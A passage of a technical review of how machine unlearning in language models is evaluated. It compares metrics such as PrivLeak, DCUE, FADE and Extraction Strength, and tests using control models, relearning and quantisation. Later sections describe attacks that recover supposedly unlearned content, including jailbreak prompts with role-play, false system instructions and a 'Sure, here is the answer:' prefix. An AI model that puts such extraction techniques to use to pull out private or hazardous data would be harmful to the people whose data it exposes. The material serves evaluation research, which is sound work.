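| Gradient ascent, with training on retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent, held close to original on retain set | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
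| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 28.3 |

Who's Harry Potter is a method that first trains a copy of the model further on the forget set, then shifts the original's predictions away from the copy's. Its passage score is within about one point of the reference model's, so a reader of that column alone would conclude that it had worked. PrivLeak shows that nearly every forget-set text had become less probable than comparable texts the model had never trained on. (The paper's table labels this result under-unlearning, which contradicts its own formula.)

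Plain gradient ascent has the best PrivLeak of the methods in the table, but the resulting model is useless. It predicts all text so badly that its probabilities no longer distinguish forget-set text from holdout text. PrivLeak therefore needs to be read alongside a retain-set score, as Forget Quality does. On the novels, gradient ascent also scored 0.0 on both text measures, but its PrivLeak was −25.0, which means that the model reproduced nothing from the books but its probabilities could still be used to identify them as training data.

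PrivLeak has the same weaknesses as Min-K% Prob, the attack it is based on. *EvoMU* (2026) cautions that Min-K% Prob can vary a lot with the choice of evaluation texts.

### DCUE: core tokens and a correction

Forget Quality and PrivLeak both require a retrained reference model. Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025) object in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* that a developer who has such a model doesn't need unlearning. Their alternative, Distribution Correction-based Unlearning Evaluation (DCUE), applies when the model was trained on the forget set during fine-tuning, the later round of training that adapts a publicly available base model.

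DCUE scores only the tokens that carry the fact. GPT-4o mini turns each answer into a fill-in-the-blank question and picks the words to blank out, such as "civil engineer". In a manual check of 200 items from each dataset, these words were correct in 96 to 97 per cent of cases. The evaluator records the teacher-forced probability of these core tokens in the unlearned model and in the base model, and computes S_forget, the KS gap between the two distributions.

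The base model never trained on the forget set, but it never trained on the retain set either. Even perfect unlearning would leave a gap, because the unlearned model has learned the style of the fine-tuning data. To estimate that part, the evaluator computes the same gap on a validation set of similar questions that neither model trained on, S_val, and subtracts it:

S_corr = S_forget − min(S_val, S_forget)

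If S_forget is 0.45 and S_val is 0.15, the corrected gap is 0.30. The KS formula converts this gap into a p-value, with the number of core tokens as the sample size.

Miao and colleagues checked the correction against real reference models for Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B, using 100 random validation sets of 400 questions each. The estimated p-values nearly always matched those computed with the reference model, with one outlier for Phi-1.5 and none for Llama. The tests covered only the two extremes, a model with no unlearning and a fully retrained one. For models between these extremes, the subtraction probably makes a pass more likely. The distance from the unlearned model to the reference model is at least the distance from unlearned to base minus the distance from reference to base, so S_corr tends to underestimate the true gap.

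The paper also compares DCUE with nine existing metrics. DCUE gave the retrained model the best possible score and the original model the worst, and neither unlearning other data nor fine-tuning on new data changed this result. Forget Quality was far less stable, as unlearning other data shifted its p-value by 0.63 for Phi-1.5 and 0.54 for Llama. However, Miao and colleagues ran the stability test on the retrained model, where DCUE starts at or near its maximum, so DCUE's stability for a partly unlearned model remains unknown.

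Six unlearning methods failed the DCUE test, with p-values below 0.0001 on every forget set, while the reference model scored at least 0.90. For Phi-1.5, the original model's score fell from 5 × 10⁻⁵ on the smallest forget set to 2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ on the largest. The model had learned all the answers in both cases, so the drop is again probably due to the number of data points.

Miao and colleagues also list each method's p-value as a multiple of the original model's, which makes small effects look huge. For Phi-1.5 on the largest forget set, gradient ascent multiplied the p-value by about 15 million. By the KS formula, that increase corresponds to a reduction of only about 6 per cent in the corrected gap.

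### FADE: comparing whole output distributions

Cho and colleagues drop the reference answer altogether. Their metric, Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence (FADE), compares everything the two models might say in reply to a question. With p_R for the retrained reference model and p_U for the unlearned model,

FADE = E_R[ log( p_R(x) / p_U(x) ) ] + E_U[ log( p_U(x) / p_R(x) ) ]

E_R averages over answers x sampled from the reference model, and E_U over answers sampled from the unlearned model. The evaluator draws 100 answers per question from each model, without top-p or similar cut-offs, and scores every answer under both models. FADE is 0 when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

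For the last token of the Tamboro sentence, with all other cities grouped together, FADE is 6.5 for the original model and 2.4 for the unlearned one. If a third model refused 99 per cent of the time, while the reference model refused once in a million answers, the third model's FADE would be about 18, nearly three times the original model's.

Cho and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they applied five methods to Llama 3.1 8B on all three TOFU forget sets. They estimated how low FADE could realistically go by comparing reference models trained with three different random seeds. No method came close to that baseline. NPO and direct preference optimisation levelled off far above it, and gradient ascent and gradient difference moved further away as training continued. On the largest forget set, inverted hinge loss had near-optimal Forget Quality and good utility, but the model it produced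 repeated the word "the" when asked about Hsiao's father.

A model trained to refuse with direct preference optimisation shows both kinds of failure on the same question. One of its most likely answers was that its understanding doesn't cover the subject. Another was the verbatim TOFU answer, "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer". FADE penalises both answers, and its value doesn't distinguish the refusal from the leak.

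FADE can even be lower for a leak than for a refusal. If an unlearned model matched the reference model except that it gave Porto a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.01, it would name the city five times as often, yet its FADE would be only 0.07. The score suits the strict definition of unlearning but is a poor guide for someone who only wants the address kept out of the output and would welcome a refusal.

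The seed baseline is also less uniform than Cho and colleagues suggest when they say that reference models converge on similar guesses. The three models' guesses are similar for several professions, but one model gave "a dietitian" more than 1,000 times the probability that another did. An evaluator with only one reference model could mistake such differences for traces of unlearning.

### One leak among 400 answers

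All these comparisons pool results across the forget set, which can hide a serious leak. Suppose the reference model gives each of 400 private addresses a probability of 0.01. The unlearned model does the same for 399 of them but gives the other a probability of 1. The mean probability is 0.0100 for the reference model and 0.0125 for the unlearned model, a difference that is easy to miss.

The KS test can also miss leaked answers. With 400 questions, each one can change D by at most 0.0025, and the test detects a difference only if D exceeds 0.096. If a model matched the reference model on all the other questions, it could pass Forget Quality with 38 of 400 answers completely leaked, or 12 of 40. The AUC in PrivLeak is also an average over texts, so it can miss a few leaked texts too.

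The NeurIPS 2023 unlearning competition, which used image classifiers, compared unlearned models with retrained ones on each example. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) estimates how easily an attacker could distinguish the two kinds of model by their outputs on each example, then combines the estimates. The paper explains that two methods with similar overall results can behave very differently on many examples. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) adapts membership inference to decide, for each example, whether a model has unlearned it or never trained on it. Both approaches need many models to estimate the two distributions. According to Maini and colleagues, the competition's guidelines called for more than 500 copies, which would take too much compute for large language models.

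Comparing the unlearned model with one reference model question by question takes less compute, but some of the largest differences will be noise. With three reference models, an evaluator might flag every question on which the unlearned model scores higher than all three. But a fourth reference model would, by chance, score higher than the other three on a quarter of the questions, or 100 out of 400. The flagged questions are therefore candidates for a closer look, by sampling or by hand. For a private address, one confirmed leak is enough to fail the model.

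### When no retrained model exists

For content added in fine-tuning, the base model is the natural substitute for a reference model. Maini and colleagues found that a KS test on forget-set Truth Ratios could not distinguish the pretrained Llama-2-7B from their reference models. But DCUE's core-token probabilities needed a correction, so the substitution is safer for some scores than for others.

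Content from the original training run is harder to test because there is no earlier version of the model to compare with. The evaluator can instead use a different model that is too old to have seen the content. Lee and colleagues relied on a model's age in this way when they built the news part of MUSE on Llama 2, which Meta released before the BBC published the articles. An older model from another family may have a different tokeniser and weaker general knowledge, so it gives only a rough estimate of how often guesses succeed.

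Comparing against holdout texts requires no second model. If the evaluator randomly splits similar documents before training and keeps some out, the unlearned model should score similarly on the forget set and the holdout set, with an AUC near 0.5. The split must be random because if the holdout articles are newer or cover other subjects, the AUC can differ from 0.5 for reasons unrelated to training, and the evaluator has no reference model to correct for this. An auditor brought in after training can rarely arrange such a split, so the developer has to set the holdout texts aside before anyone asks for a deletion.

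## Testing the metrics on models whose knowledge is known

When an unlearned model gets a low score, either the content is gone or the metric has missed it, and evaluators can't tell which from the score alone. Medical researchers measure how often a diagnostic test misses a disease by giving the test to people known to have the disease and counting the negative results. Similarly, an unlearning metric's false negative rate is the share of models holding the content that score as clean, so evaluators can measure it only on models they know hold the content. To measure the false positive rate, they need models that never learned the content.

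Ordinary unlearned models can't serve as controls because nobody knows whether they still hold the content. Researchers have to train their own controls, some with the content and others without it.

### Sixty models with a known history

Dorna and colleagues did this with Llama 3.2 1B and the largest TOFU forget set. They trained 30 models on the facts in the forget set (the positive pool) and 30 without them (the negative pool). All 60 also trained on the retain set. The rest of the training data came in three versions per pool:

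| Positive pool | Negative pool |
|---|---|
| The original forget-set questions and answers | Nothing further |
| The same questions with paraphrased answers | The same questions with wrong answers |
| Biographies of the 20 authors, containing the same facts | Biographies of celebrities |

Llama 3.1 405B wrote the paraphrases and wrong answers, and a Gemini model wrote the authors' biographies from their question-answer pairs. The 60 models cover every combination of six training sets, five learning rates and two stopping points (after 5 and 10 passes over the data).

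The variants make it hard for a metric to score well by detecting format instead of facts. A model trained on wrong answers has seen every forget-set question and learned the usual sentence patterns, so a metric that rewards phrasing will give it a high score even though it never saw the correct facts. The biography models, in contrast, saw the facts but were never trained to answer these questions. Dorna and colleagues also paraphrase the questions, because TOFU tests models on the exact questions used in training.

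The positive models were trained on the content, but that doesn't guarantee they learned it. A small model trained on a biography five times at a low learning rate may not have learned the author's birthplace. The test would then count a low score against the metric even though the score is correct.

### From AUC to false negatives

A metric is faithful, in this scheme, if it gives higher scores to models with the knowledge than to models without it. With m(P) and m(N) for the scores of the positive and negative pools,

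Faithfulness = AUC( m(P), m(N) )

The AUC is the share of positive–negative pairs in which the positive model scores higher. The two pools form 900 pairs. Extraction Strength (ES), with an AUC of 0.92, ranks about 828 of them correctly, compared with about 711 for ROUGE, which has an AUC of 0.79.

An AUC is not yet an error rate, because a verdict also needs a threshold. The evaluator declares the content present if the score lies above the threshold and gone if it lies below. Two invented metrics, each tested on ten models, show how much the AUC leaves open:

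| | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of five models with the content | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 |
| Scores of five models without it | 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.65, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Most accurate threshold | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 20% |

Both metrics have the same AUC, but one in five models with the content passes as clean under metric A, and none does under metric B. An evaluator could catch every model with the content by lowering metric A's threshold to 0.25, but this would also flag two of the five clean models.

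Dorna and colleagues choose the threshold with the highest accuracy. With pools of equal size, this gives the same weight to missing a model that has the knowledge as to flagging one that doesn't. A person whose address a model might reveal would want a lower threshold, so that fewer models with the knowledge are missed.

The error rates also don't determine how often a "gone" verdict is wrong, since that depends on how many unlearned models still hold the content. Suppose 100 unlearned models are tested with metric A, and 80 of them still hold it. Of those, 16 pass, along with all 20 clean models, so 44 per cent of the passes are false. If only 20 models still hold the content, 4 of them pass, along with all 80 clean models, and 5 per cent of the passes are false.

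### Robustness under relearning and quantisation

The positive models never went through unlearning, so they do not suppress the content they hold. The most important false negatives, however, come from models that have learned to suppress it. To get closer to that case, Dorna and colleagues added a second criterion, robustness, and tested it on roughly 400 models produced by eight unlearning methods. It is unknown whether these models still hold the content, so the test looks for indirect signs that it remains despite a low score.

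The first sign is fast relearning. Dorna and colleagues train each unlearned model on the full forget set for a single pass and do the same to a retrained reference model. If the content was really gone, the two should learn at about the same speed. The score compares how far the metric rises in each:

r = (rise in the reference model) / (rise in the unlearned model)

R = min(r, 1)

If a little training raises the reference model's ES from 0.05 to 0.25 and the unlearned model's from 0.05 to 0.45, R is 0.5. The unlearned model then probably retained knowledge that ES did not detect before the training.

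Another explanation is possible when a method has pushed the score below the reference model's. Suppose the unlearned model starts at 0.00 and both models end at 0.25. R is then 0.8, which lowers the metric's rating even though the unlearned model has only caught up with the reference model.

The second sign is a rise in the score after quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. At 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and the nearest available value to both is 0.5, rounding cancels the change. Quantisation adds no information about the authors, so a higher score afterwards suggests that the content was still in the model. Dorna and colleagues ran this test only on models unlearned at a low learning rate, where changes to the weights are small and rounding is most likely to undo them.

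The formula for this test seems to run backwards as printed:

q = mᵇ / mᵃ

Q = min(q, 1)

The published values are probably the metric's score before the intervention divided by its score after, although the text defines a as before and b as after. Under the text's definitions, a metric that rose from 0.10 to 0.20 would get 1 and one that fell from 0.10 to 0.05 would get 0.5, which contradicts the stated aim that a robust score should not rise. Dividing the earlier score by the later one gives 0.5 and 1, as intended. Increases also count as failures in the caption to the quantisation plots, and the paper's formula for a third test fits the swapped labels better. The relearning formula gives the same result either way, because swapping the labels changes the sign of both differences.

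Before either test, Dorna and colleagues remove models that lost more than 20 per cent of their general usefulness. They also remove models that the metric under test classifies as not unlearned, using the threshold from the faithfulness test. The second filter makes sense, since a failed unlearning attempt can't produce a false negative if the metric already classifies it as failed. But each metric is then tested on a different group of models, so part of the difference between two robustness scores may come from the models.

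### How the twelve metrics did

The harmonic mean combines Q and R into one robustness score, and then robustness and faithfulness into an overall score. Written out, with F for faithfulness,

1 / overall = 1/(2F) + 1/(4Q) + 1/(4R)

so faithfulness gets half the weight and each stress test a quarter.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
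| Exact Memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| zlib | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
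| Loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Jailbreak ROUGE is the ordinary overlap score, computed after a prompt that starts the model's answer with "Sure, here is the answer:". Min-K%++ modifies Min-K% by first comparing each token's log-probability with the average and spread across the whole vocabulary. The twelve metrics do not include Forget Quality.

ES ranks first because of its results on the stress tests. On faithfulness alone, it ranks behind Truth Ratio, Min-K% and loss, and ties with zlib. These gaps are too small to support a firm order. For an AUC of 0.92 and two pools of 30 models, a standard approximation gives a standard error of about 0.04, but it assumes the models are independent, and these share training data and a base model.

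The four membership-inference scores (loss, zlib, Min-K% and Min-K%++) show why a metric needs both tests. Three of them separate the pools about as well as ES does, but they do badly after quantisation. A developer could use Min-K% to certify a model, quantise it for release, and find that the certificate no longer holds. Paraphrased probability scores a nearly perfect 0.98 under relearning but is the least faithful of the twelve metrics. The 0.98 is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because a score that responds weakly to the presence of knowledge may also respond weakly to its return.

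ES ranks first whether the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three columns, their plain average, or the worst of them. The choice matters more further down the ranking. Seven metrics have harmonic means between 0.69 and 0.73, and ranking by the worst column moves Truth Ratio from third place to eleventh.

The same sensitivity affects comparisons of unlearning methods. Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods on TOFU using ES, Exact Memorisation (EM), Truth Ratio and paraphrased probability, along with privacy and utility scores. SimNPO, a variant of negative preference optimisation, came first with 0.53 and gradient difference came last with 0.009. When they left out the privacy score, which rewards similarity to the reference model, gradient difference came first, so even a well-tested metric doesn't settle which method is best.

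### The earlier case for Extraction Strength

Wang and colleagues had already recommended ES, after testing it against EM, perplexity, ROUGE-L and the divergence between the original and unlearned models' predictions. They had no control pools. Instead, they argued that an attack that changes a model's behaviour but not its knowledge should not change how a good metric ranks models. They therefore computed each metric before and after an attack, for models that varied in base model (Phi-1.5 or Llama-2-7B), forget-set size and unlearning method, and measured the linear correlation between the two sets of scores.

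They used four attacks:

- Jailbreaking used two prompts. One told the model not to apologise, and the other made it begin by announcing that it knew the answer.
- Probing read predictions out of the model's middle layers through an added linear decoder.
- Relearning trained the model on the forget set for one pass.
- Token noising replaced 5 per cent of the tokens in each text at random and used the damaged text as the reference.

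Token noising shows why the test uses correlation rather than the scores themselves. Suppose a model has memorised a 20-token answer perfectly and noising changes one random token of the reference. If the model's other predictions stay the same, EM falls from 1 to 0.95, while ES, which depends on the position of the last miss, falls to 0.475 on average. Neither drop means that the model knows less. A metric can still pass if the noise lowers all models' scores by the same proportion.

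A metric can have a high correlation and still produce false negatives. For example, if three unlearned models score 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, and a jailbreak raises their scores to 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the correlation between the scores before and after the attack is 1. But with a threshold of 0.3, all three models would be classified as lacking the content before the attack and as having it afterward. Dorna and colleagues dropped the correlation for this kind of reason and instead compared the rise under relearning with that of a reference model.

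ES was clearly ahead under relearning and probing. Under jailbreaking and token noising, it was close to perplexity and EM, and ROUGE-L was again among the weakest. Wang and colleagues say that jailbreaking and probing deserve the most weight, because relearning and token noising don't meet their requirement that an attack leave the model's knowledge unchanged. Of the two attacks they favour, ES was clearly ahead only under probing.

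The probing result has its own weakness, because Wang and colleagues trained the decoders on the whole TOFU dataset, including the forget set, so a decoder could have learned some of the answers itself. Dorna and colleagues instead took their decoder from a model trained only on the retain set. The probed models then scored poorly on every metric, and nearly all metrics got a robustness of 0.99 or 1.0. Dorna and colleagues therefore left probing out of the ranking.

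Wang and colleagues also concede that they can't fully distinguish a fragile metric from a fragile unlearning method. If a score rises sharply after relearning, the metric may have missed hidden content, or the method may have left the model unusually easy to retrain. Averaging over several methods and models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The two studies' agreement on ES is therefore limited evidence, especially since both used TOFU.

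### A different winner for models that see images

In October 2026, a different metric came out best in a third test. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) followed the same design with LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that takes images as well as text, and MLLMU-Bench, a privacy benchmark that pairs questions about people with pictures. Its pools used the same six kinds of training data, and it applied the same two stress tests to 13 metrics.

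BLEU had the highest overall score at 0.950, followed by ROUGE-L at 0.921 and Truth Ratio at 0.896. BLEU, a machine translation metric, measures how many of the output's runs of one to four words also occur in the reference, with a penalty for outputs that are too short.

This does not show that BLEU is better than ES. ES and EM were not among the 13 metrics, and BLEU was not among the twelve that Dorna and colleagues tested. Only the seven metrics that appear in both studies allow a comparison:

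| Metric | Faithfulness, text | Faithfulness, images | Relearning, text | Relearning, images | Overall, text | Overall, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| zlib | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
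| Loss | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The overall rankings agree moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The faithfulness rankings do not agree, with a correlation of about −0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with seven metrics. ROUGE, for example, is the least faithful metric on text but the second most faithful on images. A metric's faithfulness therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and the data, so a result from TOFU is weak evidence about another benchmark.

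Some of the differences come from how the scores are calculated. Chen and colleagues compute quantisation robustness on an inverted scale, where a high value means that the content is gone, and divide the later value by the earlier one. Suppose a metric's knowledge score doubles from 0.05 to 0.10 after quantisation. On the original scale, dividing the earlier value by the later one gives 0.5. If inverting means subtracting from 1, Chen and colleagues' ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, so the same change looks much less serious in their study. The inverted scale probably explains part of the rise in Min-K%'s quantisation score, from 0.48 on text to 0.96 on images. It can't explain the changes under relearning, because that formula uses differences and the inversion cancels out.

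The image-and-text model may also have learned too little for a fair test of the metrics. In their separate comparison of unlearning methods, Chen and colleagues list scores for a model trained on the forget set and one trained without it. On forget-set questions, the first chose the right option 38.8 per cent of the time and the second 36.7 per cent. They filled in blanks correctly 13.5 and 12.5 per cent of the time, and their ROUGE-L scores were 0.24 and 0.21. The probability of the reference answer differed much more, at 0.50 against 0.25. If the models in the two pools resemble these, multiple-choice accuracy could hardly have separated them, and its faithfulness of 0.60 may be due more to the training than to the metric. Some of the near-perfect relearning scores could have a similar cause, because a model that never learned much has little to recover.

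The Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap that underlies Forget Quality was the most faithful of the 13 metrics, with an AUC of 0.99. It has a built-in advantage because a third of the models in the negative pool were trained on the retain set alone, as the metric's reference model presumably was, so they should resemble that model closely.

### What whole-model scores leave out

BLEU's success is surprising because it makes the same mistake as ROUGE-L on single answers. The Tamboro sentence with Lisbon in place of Porto scores 0.86, while the correct answer "He comes from Porto" scores 0 in the standard version because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference. Such a metric can still separate whole models because faithfulness compares averages over a forget set. If models with the knowledge follow the reference wording slightly more often, the errors on individual answers tend to cancel out.

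The same averaging can hide individual leaks. These control models can't show how well each metric detects such leaks, because each model was trained on either all the targeted facts or none, whereas real unlearning often leaves a few behind. Control models trained on 1, 5 or 20 per cent of the facts would show how few remaining facts each metric can detect.

An even harder test would use models that certainly contain the content but don't output it. GUARD-IT could produce such models because it leaves the weights unchanged, so any finding that the weights no longer contain the content would be a false negative. A model trained to refuse questions about the 20 authors would be a less certain control, since the training changes the weights and might also damage the knowledge.

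Such controls would also help auditors who can't run the stress tests. Relearning and quantisation require the weights and extra computation, and Dorna and colleagues recommend them for a final audit before release, not for routine use. An auditor with less access has to rely on a metric that someone else has tested, so it matters a great deal how closely the test models match the audited model.

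### Facts planted before the final round of training

In all three studies, the models learned the targeted facts during fine-tuning. This means the controls take little compute, but the resulting knowledge is unusual. The model is trained on a small set of similar texts several times in a row, shortly before the test. By contrast, a fact from the main training run may occur in many documents and wordings, mixed with billions of words on other subjects.

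ES could be less faithful for such facts because it measures completion of one particular wording. A model trained on fifty different sentences about Tamboro's birthplace may reliably produce the fact without favoring any one of those sentences. ES might work better for a passage copied across many websites than it does on TOFU. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that their setting may not reflect realistic learning or unlearning, and that their findings need to be extended to others.

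To test this, researchers would need two models with the same pretraining data, except that one model's data also contains planted texts. They could vary how often each text occurs and whether its wording varies, then see where each metric begins to miss it. The Hubble models, which have texts planted in their pretraining data, are a test bed of this kind. Pretraining 60 models this way would be very expensive, so a study would probably compare many planted texts within a few models. It would then measure errors for each text, which is also what someone needs to know when the forget set contains a single address.

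## Looking for content that a low score missed

Even a well-tested metric can be wrong about an individual model, so an evaluator who gets a low score may look for the content in other ways. An evaluator with only a chat window can change the question, and one who sees token probabilities can score the answer differently. An evaluator with the weights can also edit the model's internal activations, round the weights or retrain the model.

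The table lists what follows for each of the three claims if a check finds the content.

| Check | Access needed | One-prompt claim | Any-prompt claim | Weights claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed question | Chat window | Unaffected | Fails | Fails, unless the model could guess or infer the answer |
| Probability of the answer text | Token probabilities | Unaffected under greedy decoding | In doubt | Fails, if a model without the content ranks the answer lower |
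| Edited activations | Weights | Unaffected | Unaffected | Fails, if the edit supplies no answers |
| Rounded weights | Weights | Unaffected for the unrounded model | Unaffected for the unrounded model | Fails, if the reference model's score doesn't rise as well |
| Retraining | Weights and computing power | Unaffected | Unaffected | Fails, if the new training data lacked the answers and the reference model doesn't recover them |

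If a model answers "Lisbon" to the original question about Tamboro and "Porto" to a paraphrase, the one-prompt claim is still true, but it offers Tamboro little protection. The last three checks, by contrast, can be too strict. If a company only lets customers chat with its model, the model could fail all three even though no reasonable prompt makes it reveal Tamboro's birthplace.

### Changing the question

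In 2024, Doshi and Stickland reported that simply rewording test questions, or putting a few example questions before them, could greatly raise the accuracy of models that seemed to have unlearned hazardous knowledge. A failed attempt to recover content is weak evidence that the content is gone. For example, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* describes jailbreaks that earlier work had reported as ineffective against unlearning but that succeeded when applied carefully.

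In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on all of TOFU and used four methods to unlearn the smallest forget set, which has 40 questions about two authors. A second model then wrote attack prompts of eight types, including role-play, claims of authority, false system instructions, rewordings and passages to complete. When an attack failed, the second model revised the prompt and tried again.

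A third model, trained on TOFU to act as judge, scored each response for leakage from 0 to 1. Gupta and colleagues counted every score above 0.2 as a recovery, and their attack success rate is the share of responses counted as recoveries across 320 combinations of question and attack type for each method.

| Model | Forget Quality | Success rate, all attacks (%) | Direct questions (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
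|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 | 77.5 | 47.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 45.0 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 70.0 |
| "Unprotected base model" | – | 87.5 | – | – |

AltPO is a variant of NPO that also trains the model towards plausible alternative answers. The paper's abstract reports recovery rates of 72.8 to 84.3 per cent alongside a Forget Quality above 0.91, but the highest rate is RMU's, and its Forget Quality was 0.765. The three methods above 0.91 had recovery rates of 72.8 to 75.3 per cent. RMU's lower Forget Quality means little in itself, because with 40 questions, 0.919 and 0.765 correspond to Kolmogorov–Smirnov gaps of about 0.125 and 0.15, a difference of one question.

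The same formula casts doubt on Gupta and colleagues' decision not to attack two methods that work through the prompt. They left these methods out because their Forget Quality fell sharply on larger forget sets. For one of them, in-context unlearning, Forget Quality fell from 0.405 with 40 questions to 0.006 with 400. But the underlying gap shrank from about 0.20 to 0.12, so the method had come closer to the reference model. The score fell because the larger sample made the remaining difference easier to detect.

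Elaborate prompts seem to have added little. For three of the four methods, the direct prompts, which mostly repeat the question and ask for a factual answer, succeeded about as often as the average attack or more often. Gupta and colleagues give no success rate for the original questions, so it is unclear how much of the recovery comes from the new prompts and how much from the new metric. Forget Quality compares probabilities, while the attack success rate grades written text, so an unlearned model might have given the same answers to the original questions.

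Multiple-choice prompts had the lowest success rate for every method. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a fixed set of options makes recovery harder. The scoring may also lower the rate, because a reply that names only an option shares fewer words with a full-sentence reference answer.

### What a leakage score above 0.2 means

To check the judge, one of the researchers read ten responses without seeing the scores and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. These responses show how the threshold works:

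| Response | Correct? | Leakage score | Counted as recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author is male | Yes | 0.953 | Yes |
| His parents were an architect and a journalist (reference: florist and game developer) | No | 0.739 | Yes |
| He won the Prix Goncourt | Yes | 0.646 | Yes |
| His genre is computer programming (reference: African American) | No | 0.213 | Yes |
| He identifies as LGBTQ+ | Yes | 0.190 | No |
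| He wrote three programming handbooks (reference: three other titles) | No | 0.189 | No |
| The training data has no details about him | No | 0.150 | No |

Moving the threshold would not solve the problem, because any threshold that excludes the wrong professions also misses four correct disclosures that scored lower in the audit.

The false answer probably scored well because its wording follows the reference sentence closely except for the professions. It contains 11 of the reference's 14 words in the right order, which gives a ROUGE-L recall of 0.79. Across all 1,280 responses, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with ROUGE-L, which Gupta and colleagues treat as support for the judge. But a judge whose scores correlate so closely with ROUGE-L may also give high scores to answers that state the wrong fact in a familiar sentence pattern.

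Repeated attempts make such errors more common, because the attacking model keeps revising its prompt until the judge reports a leak. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless responses, independently each time. After one attempt, it would have flagged 10 per cent of the questions the model can't answer, and after ten attempts, 65 per cent. The audit doesn't provide a reliable error rate to correct for this, because Gupta and colleagues chose its ten responses to cover all methods and attack types.

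### The missing control

A success rate of 75 per cent is hard to interpret without the rate for a reference model retrained without data on the two authors, which Gupta and colleagues do not report. Such a model would almost certainly score above zero. If asked about the parents' professions, it might invent an architect and a journalist, and the judge would count that as a recovery.

The model could also guess the content correctly. The paper's main example of recovered content is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, but his surname means "the Kuwaiti". Another example is his gender, which most readers could infer from his first name.

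Even the 87.5 per cent for the "unprotected base model" is ambiguous. The context suggests that this model was trained on TOFU without any unlearning, but the paper also uses "base language model" for Llama before that training. If the figure came from Llama before that training, a model that had never seen the authors would have the highest success rate, so the test would not be measuring knowledge of them.

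Some responses are much harder to attribute to luck. The NPO model reproduced a 27-word sentence about how an author's style was shaped by their father's artistic skills and their mother's sociological expertise. The AltPO model named the Prix Goncourt in almost exactly the reference wording. These answers are strong evidence that both models retained some of the content, so the any-prompt claim fails for them. How much of the forget set they retained is unknown.

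*Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a Microsoft Research post by the same researchers about their study, describes a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery. The description is fair because resistance to recovery is a matter of degree and the study doesn't establish how much content survived.

Translation brought out far less. Gupta and colleagues translated the questions into seven languages and counted a leak when ROUGE-L exceeded 0.3, which happened in 33 of 1,116 cases. The rate was 10 per cent in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The zeros may come from the scoring, since widely used ROUGE code discards non-Latin scripts. Even without that problem, an answer in Hindi would share few words with an English reference. The result is so far only weak evidence that translated questions don't bring out the targeted content.

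### Scoring the answer text instead of the letter

An evaluator who can see token probabilities can keep the same question but score the answer differently. On a multiple-choice test, they can compare the probabilities of the full answer texts instead of the letters A to D. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) assumes an attacker with this access, who sees the model's outputs and its scores for possible tokens but not its weights.

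The two readings can disagree because choosing a letter takes an extra step. The model has to favour the correct answer and also connect it to the right letter. An unlearning method can disrupt the second step and leave the first intact. If option A is "Lisbon" and option B is the correct answer, "Porto", a model might rank A above B but still give the text "Porto" a higher probability than "Lisbon".

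In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used WMDP's cybersecurity questions to apply this check to publicly available models trained with unlearning methods to forget a collection of cybersecurity texts. The models' accuracy on the standard test had fallen towards the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but the news site Infobae reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer text first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

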